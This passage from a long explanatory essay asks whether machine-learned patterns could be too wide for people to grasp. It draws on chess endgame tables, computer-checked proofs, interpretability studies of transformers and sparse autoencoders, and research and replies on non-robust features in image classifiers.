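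The first participant answered that such cases depend on exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence. As far as he knew, AI programs do well in endgames because they have memorised the answers or look further ahead, not because they judge positions better. He contrasted this with AlphaGo's move 37 in its 2016 match, which surprised experts but which Go players may since have learned to understand. In fields with vastly more possible actions than a chess ending, such as designing a virus, exhaustive search is impossible, so an AI that did well would need good intuitions, and those might be beyond people. Another commenter suggested that an elegant account of the endings might exist, and that current AI understands people too poorly to write it up as a textbook.

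Experiments with game-playing networks partly support the first reply. AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse without the search, in a game small enough to check the network's estimates for every legal position. In many cases the network chose a winning move while predicting a loss. A player with a clear concept of a won position should not make that mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared the standard method, including search, with exact answers for Connect Four and for Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a grid. AlphaZero learned to play both games strongly but did not routinely match the exact answers.

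Neither Gwern nor the first participant thinks that an endgame table contains an insight, but they disagree about whether the tables are a good guide to what more capable systems will do.

### Whether the tables can be made smaller

Gwern's guess would be wrong if someone found a short and quick way to calculate the entries, so attempts to compress the tables are evidence about it. The most widely used format, Syzygy, stores the result of each position and the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Dividing the size of the files by the number of positions gives the average number of bits used per position.

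| Pieces | Positions | Size of the files | Bits per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 kilobytes | 0.56 |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes | 0.27 |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 megabytes | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | 0.34 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | 0.35 |

If wins, draws and losses were equally common and followed no pattern, storing the results alone would take 1.58 bits per position. The tables are clearly more regular than that, although some of the saving may come from one result being much more common than the others. But the space per position does not fall as the tables grow from four pieces to seven. If a fixed set of principles explained all the endings, the space per position should shrink towards zero, because the principles would take up the same space however many positions they covered. The Syzygy format has not captured any such principles.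 A better format might, because these sizes are only an upper limit on the space the tables need.

In *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization*, Gomboc and Shelton tried a kind of compression that is closer to how a person would summarise a table. They wrote each position as a row of yes-or-no digits, followed by its result. If two rows differ in only one digit and have the same result, that digit doesn't matter, and one row can replace both. Repeating this turns a list of positions into a list of rules. For king and knight against king, the whole table shrinks to a single rule, that every position is a draw. Chess players have the same rule, since one knight can't force checkmate.

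The tables for other endings shrank less. The first round of merging reduced the rows for six small endings, including the one above, from a total of 194,602 to 29,920. For all endings with up to four pieces, the finished files took 47 per cent more space than the Syzygy files after both went through the same general-purpose compressor. Gomboc and Shelton deliberately gave their program almost no chess knowledge, not even whether a king is in check. A long list may therefore mean only that the vocabulary lacks a useful term, as with the parity rule written as a sum.

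*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) reports better scaling with a different method. It stores sets of solved positions, such as all positions the first player wins within 20 moves, counting both players' moves, in *finite automata*. A finite automaton reads a position one symbol at a time and keeps track only of its current state. In the experiments, the space needed grew more slowly than the number of positions. The goal was for space to grow roughly as the square root of the number of positions, so that a set 100 times as large would need only ten times the space. The slower growth is evidence of real structure in these sets, but an automaton gives people a concept only if someone can say what its states mean, and the five-state programs of Barrington's theorem show that they may mean nothing.

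### Whether neural networks compress them

A neural network that reproduced a table exactly in much less space would be stronger evidence for a hidden concept. Wang (2023), in *Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data*, looked for such a network for checkers. The tables of the checkers program Chinook store about 40 trillion positions with up to ten pieces in 256 gigabytes, or about 0.05 bits per position. Wang describes them as "data rich" and "knowledge poor" because nobody had turned them into a few rules that people could use.

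The networks were highly accurate after training on a small random part of a table, so they had learned patterns that carried over to positions they had not seen. Looking one move ahead usually improved accuracy, and switching between this short search and the network's direct prediction raised it to about 96 per cent. An exact table must also correct the other 4 per cent. If the errors were scattered without any pattern, recording their locations alone would take about 0.24 bits per position, nearly five times what Chinook's files use to store everything. This calculation is only an illustration, because Wang did not test the networks on all 40 trillion positions, but it fits Wang's finding that Chinook's custom compression is hard to beat.

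Wang also hoped to extract features that would be useful to people and concluded that this would take more sophisticated and creative techniques. The networks' accuracy alone doesn't show whether they contain concepts that nobody has identified or many small regularities that together get most positions right.

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked a language model to write all the weights of a small network from the rules of a game, without training. The networks were exact when a good move had a sign that they could detect in a single pass, such as an immediate checkmate. In two chess endings with three pieces, the networks succeeded at 84.9 and 100 per cent of one-move tactics but in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of full games against a competent opponent. A player that used the same hand-written evaluation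 but searched two moves ahead, one by each side, beat the network in every game. The only exact networks for these endings stored one entry for every position.

Garrido Merchán counted how many such entries each game needed after the language model had written whatever rules it could. The count was 7 per thousand positions for a small version of Connect Four, 18 for tic-tac-toe and 1,000 for the two chess endings. It was 890 for Wythoff's game, even though that game has had a simple solution since 1907. Two players take turns removing counters from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from the piles (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on if the opponent plays correctly. The smaller number in the kth pair is k times the golden ratio, about 1.618, rounded down, and the larger number is the smaller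 plus k.

A table that seems to need almost one entry per position can have a rule that fits in two sentences. Garrido Merchán calls his counts upper limits on the size a game requires. The result for the two chess endings can't rule out a smaller network, especially since people win simple endings such as king and rook against king with a plan they can learn in an afternoon.

### Long proofs

Mathematicians have met a related difficulty since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The plan of the proof is short. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest of them. This map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. For every arrangement on the list, mathematicians can replace the map with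 a smaller one, colour that with four colours, and convert the result into a four-colouring of the original. The original map therefore doesn't need a fifth colour, which contradicts the assumption.

A reader can follow this plan without being able to survey the list, which had well over a thousand arrangements in the first proof. Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced it to 633 in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier had a computer check the whole proof in formal logic in 2005. Each arrangement is checked separately, so nobody has to consider hundreds of them together. But nobody has found a short explanation of why they all pass, and there may not be one beyond the hundreds of separate facts.

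The proof about Boolean Pythagorean triples is much longer and has even less of a plan. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether one can colour all the whole numbers red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible for those up to 7,825. The second set has more than 10^2300 possible colourings, but a computer can rule out huge numbers of them at once. If 5 and 12 are both red, for example, 13 has to be blue, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. Every step is about this simple, but the full proof took up about 200 terabytes, more than ten times the space of the seven-piece chess tables.

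A person could follow any line of this proof, and software can check all of it, but reading it would not explain why the limit is 7,825. The program that found the proof did not use a shorter argument either. It split the problem into cases and eliminated them, much as an endgame program works through positions.

OpenAI's recent mathematical results are a different kind of case, because a model wrote them up as papers in ordinary mathematical language. In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the release includes versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check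 proofs, and that more will follow.

Much of the work remains unverified. Some manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI accepts that some of these may contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. An advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The group had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish its own.

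A Lean check would establish that the steps of a proof follow from one another. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked, and they might accept the result without seeing why it holds. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. If mathematicians don't understand one of these proofs at first, the reason could be poor exposition or unfamiliar definitions, which people can overcome with time. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, which is little evidence for judging whether the model had a compact idea that the written proof obscures.

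To show that any of these cases involves an irreducibly wide concept, someone would have to find a compact form of the result that a machine actually uses, and then show that people cannot learn it in steps. The endgame tables and the Pythagorean proof are enormous, but nobody has found such a form in either. The model behind the 722 manuscripts might have one for some of its results, but mathematicians have only just begun to read the manuscripts.

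## What the insides of trained networks show

Nobody has found a compact form of the chess tables, but researchers have found a compact form of a much smaller table inside a network that learned it. The smaller table is for addition modulo 113, which works like the hours on a clock. When a total is 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. With 113 choices for each of the two numbers, the table has 12,769 entries.

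### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of these entries. It soon got those entries right but most of the rest wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly all the others right too. A list of its more than 220,000 weights doesn't explain how, and at 32 bits each the weights take up about 80 times as much space as the table.

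The researchers worked out the method by rewriting the network's numbers with a *Fourier transform*, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network stores 128 numbers for each of the 113 possible inputs. Written as waves, these contain only six frequencies of any noticeable size out of a possible 56, and the later parts of the network use five of the six. With them the network adds by rotation, in four steps:

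1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency 14, the number a becomes 14a/113 of a full turn. For 100 this is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another, or about 140 degrees. For 50 it is about 70 degrees. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The total here is about 210 degrees.
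3. It compares this total with the angle of every possible answer. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match and less for anything else. The answer 37 also has an angle of about 210 degrees, so its score is 1.
4. It does the same at the other four frequencies and adds up the scores.

One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14, the angles of 37 and 45 differ by only about 3 degrees, so the wrong answer scores almost as well as the right one. The other frequencies separate them:

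| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

This calculation gives the five frequencies equal weight, which the network does only approximately. The network processes the frequencies in parallel, but a person can work through them one at a time, keeping a running total for each possible answer on paper. The method is short, and a person using it has to hold little in mind at once.

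The five frequencies pass both of Freiesleben's tests for representing a concept. They appear in the network's activity whenever it adds, and removing any one of them makes its predictions significantly worse. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these frequencies from the output scores, the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, fell by 70 per cent. The part of the output that the explanation did not cover was therefore not helping the network predict.

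Some of the unexplained activity during training came from memorisation. The network memorised its examples in about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the rotation method while still relying on what it had memorised, and only then did it discard the memorised answers. A researcher who examined the network halfway through might have mistaken the memorised answers and the compact rule, which shared the same weights, for a single method that was very hard to understand.

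The compact form also varies between networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers like this one use between three and eight frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no attention use half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for this table. Describing the second kind of network would take about ten times as many parts, but someone who understands one rotation needs no new idea to understand the rest. Different training settings can also lead networks to use different methods.

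This network was relatively easy to understand, because the researchers knew what it was computing before they looked inside, and mathematicians had been using Fourier transforms for about two centuries. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they point out that larger models perform harder tasks using more mechanisms, which are also larger.

### Many features on one curve

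Researchers studying a large language model usually don't know in advance which terms will make it simple to describe. Its features rarely match single units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

One reason is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has numbers to store them in, as long as few are active at once. For example, it can store three features in two numbers by giving each a direction on a flat sheet, 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5. The network can remove this interference by setting negative readings to zero. If two features are active together, each with a strength of 1, both read 0.5 instead, and that error remains.

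A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites each list of activations h as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

where each d is a direction from a large dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature and e is the error left over. Training discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any particular input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. They can also draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt affected one another and the output.

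*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related kind of dictionary, with ten million features, to study how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in documents that limit each line to a fixed number of characters. People can see when a line is running out of room, but the model receives text as code numbers for tokens (words and parts of words), and these numbers don't indicate the tokens' lengths. The model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how many are allowed, and whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the lines hold 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

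The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far in the line. Each responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. An attribution graph shows these features separately, each with its own connections to other features. But when the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. The ten features mark places along this curve, which represents a single quantity, the character count.

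The curve also made the next step easier to explain. To detect the end of a line, the model must compare the current character count with the line's width, which it represents on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. One of these heads alone would give similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different rotations can together tell them apart. The model represents the remaining space and the next word's length along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

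Experiments supported this account. Removing the six dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions of line breaks and hardly anything else. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to the symbol pair "@@", which marks a position in some computer files. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line breaks, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

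Counting was the most complicated part. Five attention heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token. The sum of these estimates predicts the true count well, and heads in the second layer improve the prediction. No single head contains the count, but because their contributions add up, a person can examine them one at a time. The computation is therefore narrow even though it is spread over many parts of the network.

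Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of the feature-by-feature description a "complexity tax". They could not have avoided it from the start. Their first attempts, which did not use features, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities and did not know to separate the line's width from the current count. They needed the features to discover the curve, which then replaced most of the features. It also helped that the quantity they were studying is easy to measure. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, they had only the features.

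Automatic labels can add to a model's apparent complexity. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on freely available models, found that automatically written descriptions of features often miss what those features do in counting. A reader of these descriptions could conclude that the model uses dozens of obscure properties of text, when it is mostly counting.

### How much remains unexplained

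The size of the error e roughly indicates how much of a larger model these methods leave out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) applied three sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average, from a dictionary of up to 34 million, and explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

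Neither figure measures how much a person must hold in mind. Three hundred active features are far more than anyone can consider at once, but most are irrelevant to any given decision, and others may be points on a curve. The error is also hard to interpret, because the size of a part of the activity does not determine how much it affects the output.

A more direct measure is how often researchers feel they understood what happened. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they had usually explained only part of the mechanism. They were studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by 2026 standards, and they judged their own success. The other three-quarters include prompts where the dictionary lacked the right features,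 the graph had too many connections to follow, or attention did something the graph doesn't explain.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this kind of judgement with a measurement. They proved that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy and asked how short the proof could be. Their networks were small transformers trained to report the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63, there are almost 17 million lists. Someone who knows how the network works can check far less. If the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that receives the most attention, those two properties can be checked separately, without trying every combination.

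The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted methods of proof and tried them on 151 networks that differed in their random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. A vague account of a network won't support a short proof with a strong guarantee, even if it sounds convincing.

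Their main difficulty was with small errors that have no pattern. A simplified account of a weight matrix leaves a remainder, and a short proof can't include a check of every number in it. The proof has to use a worst-case bound for each remainder, and these bounds build up from one step to the next until the guarantee is almost useless. In practice the errors may largely cancel, but confirming this requires checking them, which makes the proof long again. So even if a person has correctly understood a network's main method, the proof can remain long because of details that contain nothing to understand. A long proof can also be narrow, as the one about Pythagorean triples is.

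### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model is ready to express. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the tool finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to use that word, either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to pick out a general readiness to use the word and exclude connections that exist in only one context.

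Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments done mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" becomes active inside the model, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The model had reached its answer through an intermediate result that people have a word for.

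About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model could still write fluently, classify sentiment and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that require several steps fell almost to zero. It did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep track of the intermediate results internally.

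*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an invited commentary, compares the 25 directions with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 is too high, because several words may describe different aspects of one object. Another of Anthropic's experiments supports them. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared among the lens's top 25 words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, the model represented the category, so nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including animals the model had not yet reached.

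Six unrelated words is close to the human range, but the two figures come from very different tests. The model's attention heads can also retrieve information from the whole list, so it has more available than these six words.

The experiments offer some support for the idea that most of a model's multi-step reasoning uses a few ideas with ordinary names, which would make it fairly easy for people to follow. But the lens can find only ideas that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. It would miss a concept with no name, or show it as a handful of loosely related words. The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers.

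Much of the remaining 90 per cent or more of the activity concerns grammar and other routine details of the text, so it is not a store of strange concepts either. It normally includes the number of characters in a line, which enters the workspace only when a task requires it. People can easily understand the curve that represents this number, so some representations that the model does not put into words are still easy for people to learn.

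### How many inputs act together

The most direct way to look for wide concepts might seem to be counting how many inputs a model combines. Interaction order does this without looking inside the network at all. Choose a group of inputs S, such as a few words in a sentence. For each smaller group T within S, including the empty group and S itself, run the model with only the inputs in T present, and call its output v(T). The joint effect of the group is then

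I(S) = sum over all T in S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of inputs in each group. The formula subtracts everything that smaller groups can account for, so I(S) is zero if nothing new happens when all of S is present. The order of the interaction is |S|.

Suppose a model rates how positive a review is. It gives 0 to an empty review, −0.1 to "not", −0.8 to "bad" and 0.5 to "not bad". Adding the two words' separate effects would predict −0.9 for "not bad". The actual score is 1.4 higher, and this difference is the interaction between the two words.

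Halford's participants could handle interactions of up to about four variables. An interaction of order 30 would be far too large for anyone to take in at once, so one might expect some interactions of this size to be irreducibly wide concepts.

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng et al., 2022) measured a related quantity in several kinds of network. This was the joint effect of two inputs, such as two patches of a photograph, when a certain number of other inputs were also present, averaged over many choices of those other inputs. The joint effects were strong when very few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, but weak in between. The paper concluded that networks tend to learn very simple and very complex interactions and to miss those of intermediate complexity, and it described this as a difference from human thinking.

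The strong effects at the complex end are less alarming than they sound. A photograph with most of its patches missing is unlike anything in the network's training data, so two patches may have a joint effect only when nearly all the others are visible because the picture looks normal only then. The averaging may also explain part of the dip, since there are far more ways to choose half of the other inputs than almost none or almost all of them, and positive and negative effects cancel more completely in an average over many choices.

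The formula is hard to apply to language models because it needs a run of the model for every group of words, and a 20-word text has more than a million groups. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They hid different selections of words and used methods from error-correcting codes to work out which groups caused the changes in output. This works for inputs with about a thousand parts. On long texts, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each word separately.

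Butler and colleagues then reported in *ProxySPEX* (2025) that important interactions among larger groups of words usually come with interactions among smaller groups inside them. Their method uses this pattern to reduce the number of model runs to about a tenth. This is mildly encouraging for human learners, because someone who wants to understand how four words work together can often begin with two of them, much as people build larger chunks from smaller ones. But both methods look for a small number of strong interactions. If a model's answer depended on thousands of weak ones, most of them would end up in the part of the output that the methods fail to reproduce.

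These measurements cannot establish that a concept is too wide for people, because the order of an interaction depends on what counts as an input. The addition network has only two inputs, so no interaction can have an order above two. If the same numbers came as binary digits, each would need seven digits, and the order could be as high as 14. The results also depend on the terms used to express the effects. By the formula above, the five-switch parity rule has 31 interactions, which are the 31 terms of the sum given earlier. Writing "on" as −1 and "off" as 1 turns the rule into a single product of five numbers, with no smaller interactions.

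Even with the inputs fixed, order is different from width. A parity rule on 1,000 switches has an order of 1,000, but a person can apply it by remembering one bit. A rule with a low order can also require a lot of memory. Suppose someone reads out the settings of one row of 500 switches and then those of a second row, and the listener has to count the positions where both switches are on. Each position contributes separately, so every interaction is between two switches, but the listener has to remember all 500 settings in the first row. The task is easy on paper, as with the hidden weighted bit function.

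### What the remainder might be

When a method fails to explain part of a network, there is some support for each of the possibilities described at the beginning, and for a few more mundane ones. Some of what is left unexplained is noise. In the addition network, the researchers improved the predictions by deleting what they had not explained.

Some of what remains unexplained comes from the tools. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the autoencoders' error from the original activations, which would not be possible if the error were pure noise. Larger dictionaries also reconstruct poorly mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so adding more features may not be enough. The model may be using shapes, such as the character-counting curve, that a list of separate directions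 describes badly.

Other parts of the remainder may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording noted in 2019 that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions made no sense to people. This fits their view that much of what a capable network learns follows no general rule. But compression methods can improve, so 100,000 is only an upper limit on how many numbers such a task needs.

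Some parts of trained networks that were once unexplained also turn out to contain concepts people can hold in mind. Before October 2025, nobody had described the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, and now anyone can learn about it from an article. It took the researchers months and several wrong turns to find the curve, but a reader can understand it without holding more in mind than other ideas in geometry require.

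No comparable example exists of an irreducibly wide concept, but current methods would probably miss one. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that a few strong features explain each activation. If a model relied on thousands of weak directions that were meaningful only in combination, an autoencoder would leave most of them in its reconstruction error, mixed with noise and everything else it failed to capture.

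## Patterns that models use and people do not see

Researchers can also find an unfamiliar pattern without looking inside a network, if the network answers correctly where people see nothing to go on. Correct answers on new data show that the pattern is real, but not why people miss it. There are three possible reasons:

- The eye does not pick the pattern up, because the differences are too faint or too fine to notice.
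- People could see the pattern, but nobody has trained them to look for it, as with the sexing of chicks.
- The pattern has too many interacting parts for people to consider together.

Only the last reason concerns working memory.

### Training a network on invisible changes

An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a photograph of a banana that a network classifies as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile after tiny changes.

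Researchers had mostly treated such errors as flaws in the networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the changes act on patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. They called these patterns *non-robust features*. They defined a feature as any number that can be calculated from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an opponent makes the most harmful change of a permitted size to the image.

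Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly, so that the network assigned it to a different class. For example, a cat became a "deer".
3. They changed the label to match the alteration. People still see a cat, so to them the label looks wrong.
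4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which give the brightness of three colours at each pixel. The largest permitted change, spread evenly over these numbers, would have moved each by less than one per cent of its range.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked the new classes at random. In the other, they gave each class a fixed replacement, so all the cats became "deer" and all the dogs became "frogs". They also repeated the experiment with a simplified version of ImageNet.

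| Photographs used for training | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed replacements | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. With fixed replacement labels, a network that learned only what people see would call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7 per cent, so the altered cat images must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer.

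Networks of other designs also learned from the altered photographs, so the changes were not specific to the first network's weights. Among the five designs that Ilyas and colleagues tried, those that learned most from the altered photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if different networks pick up the same non-robust features.

### Two measures of a small change

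Ilyas and colleagues trace the effect to a mismatch between two metrics, one based on how the data vary and the other on what people count as a small change. They work this out for a simple two-class problem, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two independent measurements. Measurement A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If both vary in the usual bell-shaped way, the best classifier divides each average by the square of the standard deviation to get a weight. This gives

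score = A + 40B,

and the classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time. Measurement B alone would be right 97.7 per cent of the time, and A alone only 84 per cent.

A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering B by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and changes the answer to "dog". In absolute terms this change is small, since typical cats and dogs differ by 2 in A. But B varies so little within a class that the change is large relative to the variation in the data, at four standard deviations.

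Researchers can make a network more robust by *adversarial training*, which means showing it altered examples with their correct labels during training. In a slightly simplified version of the two-class problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that this replaces the variance s² of each measurement with

s²/2 + 1/λ + √(s²/λ + s⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the permitted changes get larger. With λ = 10, the score in the example becomes about 0.84A + 0.85B. Turning a typical cat into a "dog" now takes a change of about 0.77, compared with 0.12 before. But accuracy falls to about 86 per cent, because the classifier relies much less on its better measurement.

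Non-robust features are the clearest real case of a compact pattern that people cannot see. In the example, the rule for using B is very short, and people would miss B only because its differences are so small. A non-robust feature in a photograph may combine thousands of numbers, but it is still narrow if it is only a weighted sum of them. Features deep inside a network can be more complicated than sums, and the experiment did not measure how much a person would need to hold in mind to compute them.

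Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations of a model cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as it relies on non-robust features. Freiesleben and König (2023) cite such research in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* when they question whether people will ever understand the concepts that machine-learning models use. Both go further than the evidence supports. An explanation that points to visible parts of a photograph will certainly fail, but people could understand a measurement like B if an instrument displayed it, as they understand infrared light.

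### The published replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment, with answers from the original team. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the experiment independently and found the same effect.

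Goh tested a less interesting explanation, that an alteration might slightly strengthen something people can see, such as the blue of the sky when a dog is relabelled "aeroplane". He found that this contributed a little when the new classes were random, but found no evidence of it when each class had a fixed replacement.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are simply faults in one network. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, gave the right answer. Standard adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52 or 82 per cent of the time, depending on how he limited the changes. His fooled one less than 2 per cent of the time. When he used them in the relabelling experiment, the new network got fewer than 3 per cent of ordinary photographs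 right, because it had learned from what people see in the pictures and so usually called a cat a deer.

He also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in each pixel and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple rule would still work after very large changes to the pixels. But the network had memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, reversed nearly all its answers. The squares contain no hidden pattern, so fooling a network with an invisible change does not by itself prove that the network uses one.

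Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. He trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1 per cent of test photographs correctly, and had it label the training set. He then kept only the 18,768 photographs it had labelled wrongly, unaltered. A new network trained only on these photographs, with their wrong labels, labelled 49.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that a network's mistakes pass on information about that network.

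*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers that this information consists of features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog". The second network will then learn the same association, which often gives the right answer. Nakkiran's result supports this reply. His photographs were also labelled with one network's mistaken answers, but the next network learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs from them. So mistaken answers are not enough for the next network to learn from, and the alterations must involve features that other networks can use too. The original team also accepted that some adversarial examples are faults, and said they had never meant to deny it.

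### Useful for which learners

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help with other kinds of training. They made one set of images that kept only the robust features that networks learn from labelled photographs, and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways. One used labels, and the other three, which included filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise, did not. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier could sort photographs using what each network had learned.

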